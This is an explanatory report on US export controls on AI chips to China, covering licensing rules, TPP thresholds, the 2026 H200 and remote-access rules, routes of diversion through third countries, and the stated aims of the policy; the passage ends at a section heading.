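# US export controls on AI chips: whether they hold back frontier AI in China, and how chips reach China through third countries

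## AI chips, computing power and export licenses

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to slow the development of advanced AI in China. Companies need a US government license to ship powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the government's policy was to refuse applications. The government has revised the restrictions repeatedly. The latest large revision took effect on November 19, 2026 and extends them to data centers outside China that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

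### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B300. A laptop's main processor works through a program a few steps at a time, while an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Almost all of a language model's computation consists of such arithmetic. The design grew out of graphics chips for video games, so these processors are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs.

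A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a user's request. A big training run needs many chips working together for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small jobs that a company can spread over separate groups of chips, and it requires more chips as the number of users grows. Training and inference overlap more than they used to, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and each attempt requires running the model.

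Both activities use up compute, the amount of calculation available to a developer. That amount depends on how many chips the developer has, how fast they are and how long the developer can use them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Training one on a single chip would take far too long, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip processes a share of the data or a slice of the model, calculates how its part of the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step. Slow links between the chips leave them idle until those results arrive. Slow memory also leaves a chip idle, since a processor can calculate only as fast as it receives data. Makers of AI chips therefore stack layers of memory close to the processor, which is called high-bandwidth memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls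 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes per second, against 25 gigabytes per second for traditional memory.

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it combined high speed with fast links to other chips. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written just after the rules came out, interpreted this as an attempt to restrict data center chips but not those in game consoles. A developer can make up for slower chips, at least partly, by buying more of them and accepting the waste, and CSIS lists the failure to allow for this among the oversights of 2022. China's total compute therefore matters more than the rating of the best chip it can buy.

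### Who makes the chips and who handles them

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, using machines from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, which held 53 and 38 percent of that market in 2023, according to CSIS. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, typically eight to a server in the H100 generation. Cloud companies buy the servers in bulk and rent out time on them, while distributors resell them to smaller customers.

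Nvidia's share of AI chip sales was especially high in China, at 95 percent in 2022, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited by CSIS. Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers who switch to another company's chips have to solve again many problems that CUDA already solves.

A government that wants to control the design or manufacture of advanced chips has to deal with only a handful of large companies, all of which have much to lose. But once servers containing these chips leave the assembler, they go to many buyers in dozens of countries, any of whom can resell them.

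### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the President to regulate exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and whether a listed item needs a license depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. An exporter looks up the chip's entry, checks the destination, buyer and intended use, and applies to BIS for a license before shipping if any of these requires one.

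License requirements also apply to reexport, which means sending the item from one foreign country to another, and to transfer to a new user within the same country. If a Malaysian company resells a server full of controlled Nvidia chips to a buyer in Shanghai, it needs an American license, even though neither party is American and the server was already outside the United States.

The outcome of a license application depends on the review policy for that kind of chip and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. CSIS described the 2022 policy for China as "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban." Under case-by-case review, which is more lenient, officials weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.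 The Congressional Research Service notes that this applies only if an independent laboratory in the United States first tests the chips to confirm that they are within the permitted limits.

Some license requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid these requirements by deliberately not asking. But if a seller asks and the buyer deceives it with convincing documents, the seller may have broken no rule, even though the chips still go to a forbidden use or user.

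The rules often refer to Country Group D:5, the countries the State Department identifies as under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The group is a column in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table that sorts countries for licensing purposes. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. Macau is a separate entry, which is why the phrase "D:5 or Macau" appears throughout the regulations.

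The license requirement also covers any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the chips are delivered. It therefore applies when a Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary buys chips, but the Chinese company can try to avoid it by having an unrelated Singapore company buy them.

### Why US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

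Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers an H200 even if it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a server plant elsewhere in Asia and on to a customer without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the rule, which works in three steps for AI chips.

1. The item has to be of a controlled kind, such as an advanced AI chip or a computer containing one.
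2. It has to have an American ancestor. One possibility is that the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, for instance the design programs that engineers use to lay out its circuits. The other is that it comes from a plant that is itself the product of such technology, or that contains a "major component" of which this is true. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, including equipment for testing.
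3. The destination has to fall within the rule. The 2024 version covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for companies anywhere with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. The scope is now worldwide.

Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 revision kept that worldwide scope, although BIS also used it to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had never enforced that rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide.

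Advanced chips are easy to trace to US technology because, according to CSIS, every advanced chip factory in the world depends critically on it. A chip that passes all three steps is "subject to" the regulations, but exporting it doesn't necessarily require a license. The exporter still has to check the destination, user and use to determine whether one is needed, and many sales to friendly countries don't need one.

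Taiwan's TSMC and its peers comply with the US rule, which claims jurisdiction over their factories, because they could otherwise lose their supply of American machines, spare parts and on-site engineers. The same threat stops Chinese designers of high-end AI chips from using foreign factories, so they have to get their chips made in China.

### Four sources of compute for a Chinese developer

The simplest source is lawful purchase, either of an American chip for which BIS has granted a license or of a weaker one that needs no license. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and H800, with chip-to-chip links just slow enough to stay under the limit, and sold them in China until BIS restricted them in October 2023. Companies still have chips in their data centers that they bought before a rule changed, and CSIS mentions evidence of significant stockpiling. Of the four sources,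 licensed sales are the easiest for the US government to count because exporters must apply to it for the licenses.

Chinese-made chips come mainly from Huawei, which designs them, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which manufactures them. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but in 2023 it produced a processor for a Huawei phone that was a generation more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. It did this by printing each fine pattern in several passes on older machines. Restrictions on selling Nvidia's chips do not stop this production and may encourage it, because customers who would have bought American chips turn to Huawei instead. Separate controls on manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to limit Chinese production.

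Smuggled chips are American chips moved into China unlawfully. Smuggling is one form of diversion, in which a chip goes to a user or place that its license or the rules do not allow. A typical scheme needs a buyer in a country where the sale looks ordinary. By the end of 2024, investigative reporters had described single orders worth more than $100 million, and CSIS stresses that these included whole servers as well as loose chips. A buyer of complete servers is much closer to having a working cluster for training than a buyer of loose chips.

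Developers in China can rent time on chips in a data center abroad without bringing the chips into the country. They send their data and programs over the network and can copy the trained model home. The controls began as limits on shipping hardware, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips destined for a foreign data center that supplies a large volume of compute to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's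 official term for AI under a recent executive order.) It is disputed whether all the earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of past arrangements "significant but contestable."

Smuggling and renting both run through third countries, but they call for different remedies. Smuggling is already illegal, so the government needs to detect it, whereas openly renting computing power to a Chinese company may be legal, in which case only a new rule could restrict it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, is meant to address both. Besides the requirement for data centers, it mandates licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as carrying a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.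 Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

### Two questions that depend on each other

People who argue about whether the controls limit what China's frontier models can do often write as if the amount of compute that reaches Chinese developers through third countries were known.

In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies kept buying them, however, and according to CSIS the university later built new world-leading supercomputers with the restricted Intel chips. China's progress in supercomputing therefore still depended on American processors, even though this wasn't visible from outside. CSIS uses the episode to explain why the 2022 controls cover all of China and not just its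 military, but doesn't say how many chips were involved. Under a countrywide control, a shell company in China can no longer buy the chips either, so buyers need one in a country where it can still place an order.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese developer would have bought 100,000 AI chips without export controls, and the controls cut its legal supply to 20,000. If it obtains another 50,000 through smugglers and foreign data centers, its total supply falls by only 30 percent, and its next model is only a little worse than it would have been. Someone who counts only licensed sales would think an 80 percent cut had made hardly any difference, and would conclude that chips do not matter much or that clever engineering can replace them. The result does not support either conclusion, because the developer never faced an 80 percent cut.

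If few chips leak into China and Chinese models still keep pace, smuggling does little to explain why the controls failed to hold them back. The explanation must then be stockpiles, Huawei's chips, better methods, or a weaker link between compute and capability than policymakers assume. A lag would not prove that the controls work either, since Chinese developers might have lagged anyway for lack of money, data or experienced researchers.

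Ten thousand diverted chips would be a small addition to China's total stock but a very large one to a single developer's, particularly if the developer could train on them in one cluster. The same number scattered in small lots among many buyers would be more useful for running models than for training a new one.

A government's next steps should depend on these distinctions. If the chips matter and are reaching China despite the controls, there is a case for inspectors, chip tracking and rules on rental. Tighter enforcement would achieve very little, and would reduce American companies' sales, if China's developers can do without the chips.

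## What the rules restrict

Whether a chip needs a license for China depends mainly on how fast it calculates. The regulations measure that speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is processing. Most AI chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both lengths give about the same TPP. When the results differ, the highest one counts.

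According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, and multiplying the 8-bit figure, 1,979, by 8 gives the same result. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which the chip reaches only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368.

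### The thresholds

The control list classifies AI chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. The most tightly controlled chips fall under paragraph 3A090.a, which covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern factories. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together to get most of an H100 back. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, so it would still be in 3A090.a. To keep a chip with a TPP of 4,700 out of 3A090.a, the designer would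 have to spread its circuits over at least 794 square millimeters, which is close to the largest chip that standard lithography machines can print in one exposure.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers chips just weaker than those in 3A090.a. These have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS made them eligible for an exception under which an exporter who notifies the bureau in advance may not need a full license. Neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming cards are exempt.

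The H20 falls just outside both parts of 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points under the 2,400 limit, and its density is 2.9 against a limit of 3.2, if its silicon has the same area as the H100's. None of these tests covers memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which matters for inference because the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. In April 2025 the government closed this gap with a letter telling Nvidia that the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds would need a license for China. Such a letter binds the company that receives it without changing the published thresholds.

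### Why the 2022 limit let the H800 through

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, had no density test. It covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H100 exceeded both limits. For the H800, Nvidia kept the H100's processor and reduced the speed of its links to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 therefore needed no license, even though it could do as much arithmetic as the H100.

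How much the slower links delayed training depended on the buyer's software. Programmers can have chips exchange one set of results while calculating the next, which avoids much of the delay. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Restricting link speed therefore limits training only weakly, and a chip designer can comply by changing one feature of a finished product.

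The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, replaced the link test with the density test. Processing performance alone was now enough to bring a chip under control. According to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, the bureau released two other rules with it. One covered chipmaking equipment, and the other added companies to the Entity List, the US list of companies and people abroad to whom exports need a special license.

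The table applies the successive tests to five Nvidia chips, including some that came out after the test in question.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test | Under the January 2026 limits on speed and memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled | 3A090.a | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Not controlled | 3A090.a | Yes |
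| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Not controlled | Neither paragraph | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Controlled | 3A090.a | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Controlled | 3A090.a | No |

### Buyers outside China

The 2022 rule covered chips going to China itself. In 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for sales to companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they take delivery. It also began requiring licenses for several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these countries are in groups D:1 and D:4, which the US government uses for national security and missile technology concerns. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and most of the rest of Southeast Asia could still get chips without a license if they had no Chinese parent.

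The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's last large rule and would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier was the United States and close allies such as Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, where companies could buy chips under an exception if they promised not to pass them on. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the promise also covered renting out the chips' computing power, and for shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, companies had to give it to BIS in writing before the first delivery. The third tier was D:5 and Macau, where license applications were still normally refused.

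Most countries were in the middle tier. BIS gave each a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, with separate allowances for small orders and for data center operators that met security standards. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose weights are not published.

Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, since some had restated older guidance. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) calls this an "informal rescission" and mentions another rule from the period, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published and then paused. That rule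 would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

A less prominent rule from January 2025 did take effect. A Chinese chip designer can order from a factory in Taiwan and describe its AI chip as something harmless, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) makes the factory presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. The factory can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

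### January 2026: H200s for China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The implementing rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. It requires chips to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits appear to be based on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next generation, the B200 and B300, is well above both limits.

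Chips under these limits are still in 3A090.a and need a license, and only exporters who meet a long list of conditions qualify for case-by-case review. BIS expected the more lenient policy to bring roughly 100 more applications a year.

The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of that product's total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If American buyers had taken a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so US sales of newer chips do not raise the allowance for the H200, which stops growing once American customers stop buying that chip.

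The laboratory that tests the chips may check a sample of each batch, but it must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The tests take place in the United States, and the lenient policy covers only exports from there, so chips made in Taiwan must be shipped to the United States before they go to China. An application to ship the same chips directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial.

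Other conditions concern who uses the chips once they are in China. Military and intelligence users may not use them, either on site or remotely. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The cloud company may not give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees. These conditions rely heavily on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter.

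The rule kept the presumption of denial for companies with a Chinese parent that want H200s outside China. A Chinese internet company could therefore have an application considered for H200s in its Shanghai data center but expect a refusal for the same chips in its Singapore one, although US officials would probably find it easier to inspect the chips in Singapore. The volume cap and the testing don't explain the difference, because BIS could have applied both to exports from the United States to Singapore. The policy gave such a company a reason to install chips in China or to rent them abroad from an owner with no Chinese parent.

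### November 2026: data centers that serve Chinese companies

Renting was possible because of how BIS had long interpreted "export". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from a Washington law firm, traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. In Wiley's reading, US controls did not stop a data center from serving customers in places where it could not have shipped the chips.

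The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly keeps that interpretation and instead requires a license for the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. This includes indirect access, so putting a broker between the data center and the Chinese customer does not remove the requirement. BIS reviews applications case by case.

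"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight. With B200s, it is about 330 chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have come to 2.7 times the limit, so a training run like V3's would now need a license if it took place in a rented data center abroad. Because TPP measures speed, whether a customer crosses the threshold depends on how many chips are available to it, not how many hours it uses them.

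The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator could run ten sites with 700 H100s each and remain below the threshold by keeping them independent. The threshold restricts training more than inference, because independent sites can answer users' requests but are of limited use for training one large model, which needs fast connections among all its chips.

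Under the knowledge test, BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. An exporter who does this and finds nothing has not broken the rule if the data center later takes on a large Chinese customer. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then obtain a license for the change of use, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if a foreign company has built the American chip into its own product. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt from US controls, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here.

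Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." That prospect is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but it may matter less to one that is content with the chips it has. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social media, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat.

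### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule's separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies when chips change hands within one of these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company would still need a license under the data center rule to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer from that site.

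Governments that tolerate evasion also risk penalties. The rule mentions import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

Removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, restored the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so exports to the Gulf states still need licenses. For chip factories, the rule leaves fewer ways to set aside the 2025 presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a license. A design company in Singapore or Malaysia now has a harder time getting an advanced chip made in Taiwan.

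When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### China's response and the bill in Congress

China objected the day after the rule appeared. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry went further and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it named none and also called for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi Jinping and Trump were due to meet only days later (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip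 curbs*, 2026), which may explain some of that restraint.

The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments and may still revise it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, a month before the deadline for existing data centers. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be key subjects of companies' comments. A modest change to either could decide whether a medium-sized data center needs a license.

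Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to chips in the same way as their shipment. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill will lapse if it has not cleared both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The November rule does part of what the bill is meant to do, but it applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred abroad. It doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the United States. The bill would let BIS regulate that rental. It would also let BIS act against a foreign data center's service directly, without having to show that someone knew, when the chips were shipped or transferred, what they would be used for.

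## What the rules say they are for, and why they name China

A US regulation usually opens with a preamble in which the agency explains why it is making the rule. BIS has published one with each of its AI chip rules since 2022, and the reasons it gives have changed a good deal.

### From weapons to models

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to the Chinese state's use of AI to surveil its citizens. As evidence, it cited Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including four added in 2015 for their part in supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

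AI appears in that preamble mostly as a means to these ends. BIS noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but none of the harms it described would cover a commercial chatbot. BIS justified broad controls by pointing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian and defense industry. It argued that this policy makes it harder for sellers to tell which goods are for military use, which weakens controls that depend on sellers knowing the use. BIS made this argument about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, but it applies equally to AI chips.

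According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the preambles to the October 2023 rules added "advanced or frontier AI capabilities" to the list of concerns. The stated reason was still military, namely that these capabilities could lead to better weapons.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made AI models themselves a target of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep "countries of concern" from obtaining the most advanced models or the ability to develop them. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI could enable military applications, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. A sufficiently capable general-purpose model poses these dangers regardless of who trained it or why, so the concern extends to models built by civilian companies.

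BIS explained that it had based its earlier controls on the judgment that foreign militaries and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips, whereas the new limits concerned clusters large enough to train a frontier model. For approved data center operators in most countries outside D:5, BIS set allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Each operator's allowance per country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s, to just over 5 billion in 2027, about 320,000. BIS conceded that foreign sources would keep supplying models behind the frontier, which made controls on those models pointless. It put no new limits on using American models over the internet, so the rule restricted who could hold or train the best models much more than who could use them.

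The January 2026 rule on H200 sales has a much shorter explanation. In the Federal Register, BIS cites the need to maintain US "technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. It does not discuss Chinese weapons programs or surveillance, and it mentions military users only as customers the exporter must exclude. The conditions on these sales are partly meant to ensure that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed the "capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

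The Bureau of Industry and Security went back to citing threats to justify the November 2026 rule. It wants to stop "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology against American interests, and to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. In its press release, the bureau says the aim is to prevent circumvention through third countries, and that the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

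Morrison Foerster sees a single long-term trend in the controls, "albeit in fits and starts", toward limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. This describes the direction fairly, although BIS never dropped the military argument and repeated it at length in 2025. Since then, however, BIS has treated training a top model as dangerous in itself, without having to link the developer to an army.

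### Which countries BIS names

People often argue that China must be the real target because it is the country in the security examples. The AI Diffusion Rule is a good test of this because it applied worldwide and defined countries of concern as Macau and all of Country Group D:5, roughly two dozen countries. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example of diversion, it mentioned only Chinese companies, which according to "credible open-source reporting" had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed.

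China is the only country that BIS presents as a threat in this preamble. In about 13 pages, China is named five times, once in the diversion example and four times in a summary of the 2022 rule and its military and surveillance concerns. Iran, Syria and North Korea appear once each, in a cross-reference to places that need a license for anti-terrorism reasons. The same cross-reference is in the 2022 preamble, so it looks like standard wording unrelated to AI. Macau appears often, but only in phrases that define where the rule applies. Russia does not appear.

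BIS also cites threats from non-state actors. It quotes a Homeland Security finding that AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for "both state and non-state actors", and warns that a terrorist organization with a copy of an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. This is a good reason to control weights, which anyone can copy, but a weaker reason to control chips. BIS also mentions non-state actors to support its limits on large clusters, but a terrorist group is unlikely to build and run a data center with 50,000 chips. BIS rescinded the control on weights, along with other parts of the rule, in November 2026.

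### What the naming shows

Naming China does not change what the law covers. A company from Belarus needs a license for an H100 just as a Chinese one does. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) likewise refers to Country Group D:5 and Macau as a whole.

D:5 is also a poor match for a concern mainly about frontier AI, because it follows decisions about arms embargoes and includes Somalia, Libya and Zimbabwe. Early in 2026, BIS removed Cambodia from the group because the State Department had changed its rules on arms exports the previous November.

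The diversion example does not show whether American officials want to hold back China in particular or to keep frontier AI from embargoed countries in general. China is the only country in D:5 whose companies develop frontier models and can afford to buy tens of thousands of chips. Even if officials worried equally about every country in D:5, nearly all their examples of large-scale diversion would therefore involve China.

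The history of the rules shows that China was the original target. In 2022 the new license requirement for AI chips applied only to China, apart from the standard anti-terrorism controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security justified it throughout by citing Chinese programs. A year later the bureau extended the requirement to the rest of Country Group D:5. Most of the other countries were added because they belonged to an existing category.

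In November 2026, neither the official summary nor the press release named China. Apart from the United States and Macau, the only places named in the summary are the five diversion-risk countries (Brazil and four in Southeast Asia). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) named China in its headline, and *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, a CSIS analysis (Kurland, 2026), describes a regulation "to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute". Both are almost certainly right that China is the target, so the countries named in the summary are a poor guide to the rule's purpose.

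The January 2026 rule requires exporters seeking the more lenient review to list remote users from eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. BIS evidently worries about countries other than China too, for instance about a Russian company renting H200s in a Shanghai data center. But the rule gives the more lenient review only to China and Macau, and the rest of Country Group D:5 still faces a presumption of denial.

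China now gets better terms than any other embargoed country, which is hard to explain if the only aim is to hold China back. The most likely explanation is that China is by far the largest market among them.

### Containment, security or market share

Chinese leaders see the controls as part of a campaign against their country's economy. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". The Foreign Ministry likewise complained of economic coercion in November 2026.

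American officials have denied this. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the government did not design its national security measures to gain a competitive economic advantage or to stifle China's modernization. A week later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the chip controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a small number of countries intent on challenging the United States militarily.

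Some details of the rules support the American account. China can still buy most gaming cards and the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances. The November 2026 rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which a government trying to damage the Chinese economy would probably have restricted first, because they bring in much of the revenue of China's online shops and social media companies.

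But American law doesn't separate security from economic strength as clearly as Yellen did. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security quotes the Export Control Reform Act, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. If leadership is part of security, a Chinese company that catches up with an American one is a security problem even if the military never uses its product. Three weeks before the first rule came out, Sullivan had similarly argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that for advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Beijing can therefore support part of its case with American statements, though trying to stay ahead in AI is a much narrower aim than containing an entire economy.

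The Trump administration has often treated leadership as a matter of market share. When it allowed sales of the H20 to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell China enough that its developers become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's CUDA software makes it hard for them to switch, and sales to Nvidia take orders away from Huawei. On this view, a sale to China can serve American security. One objection is that the buyer has the extra compute as soon as the chips are running, whereas the dependence takes years to build and may never develop if the Chinese government pushes companies to buy Chinese chips.

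The November rule's exemption for American companies in the five diversion-risk countries also fits the commercial view, because it favors those companies over local competitors. It has a security rationale too, since the US government can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones.

### Denial, delay and lead

These aims need different tests, and a rule can pass one while failing another.

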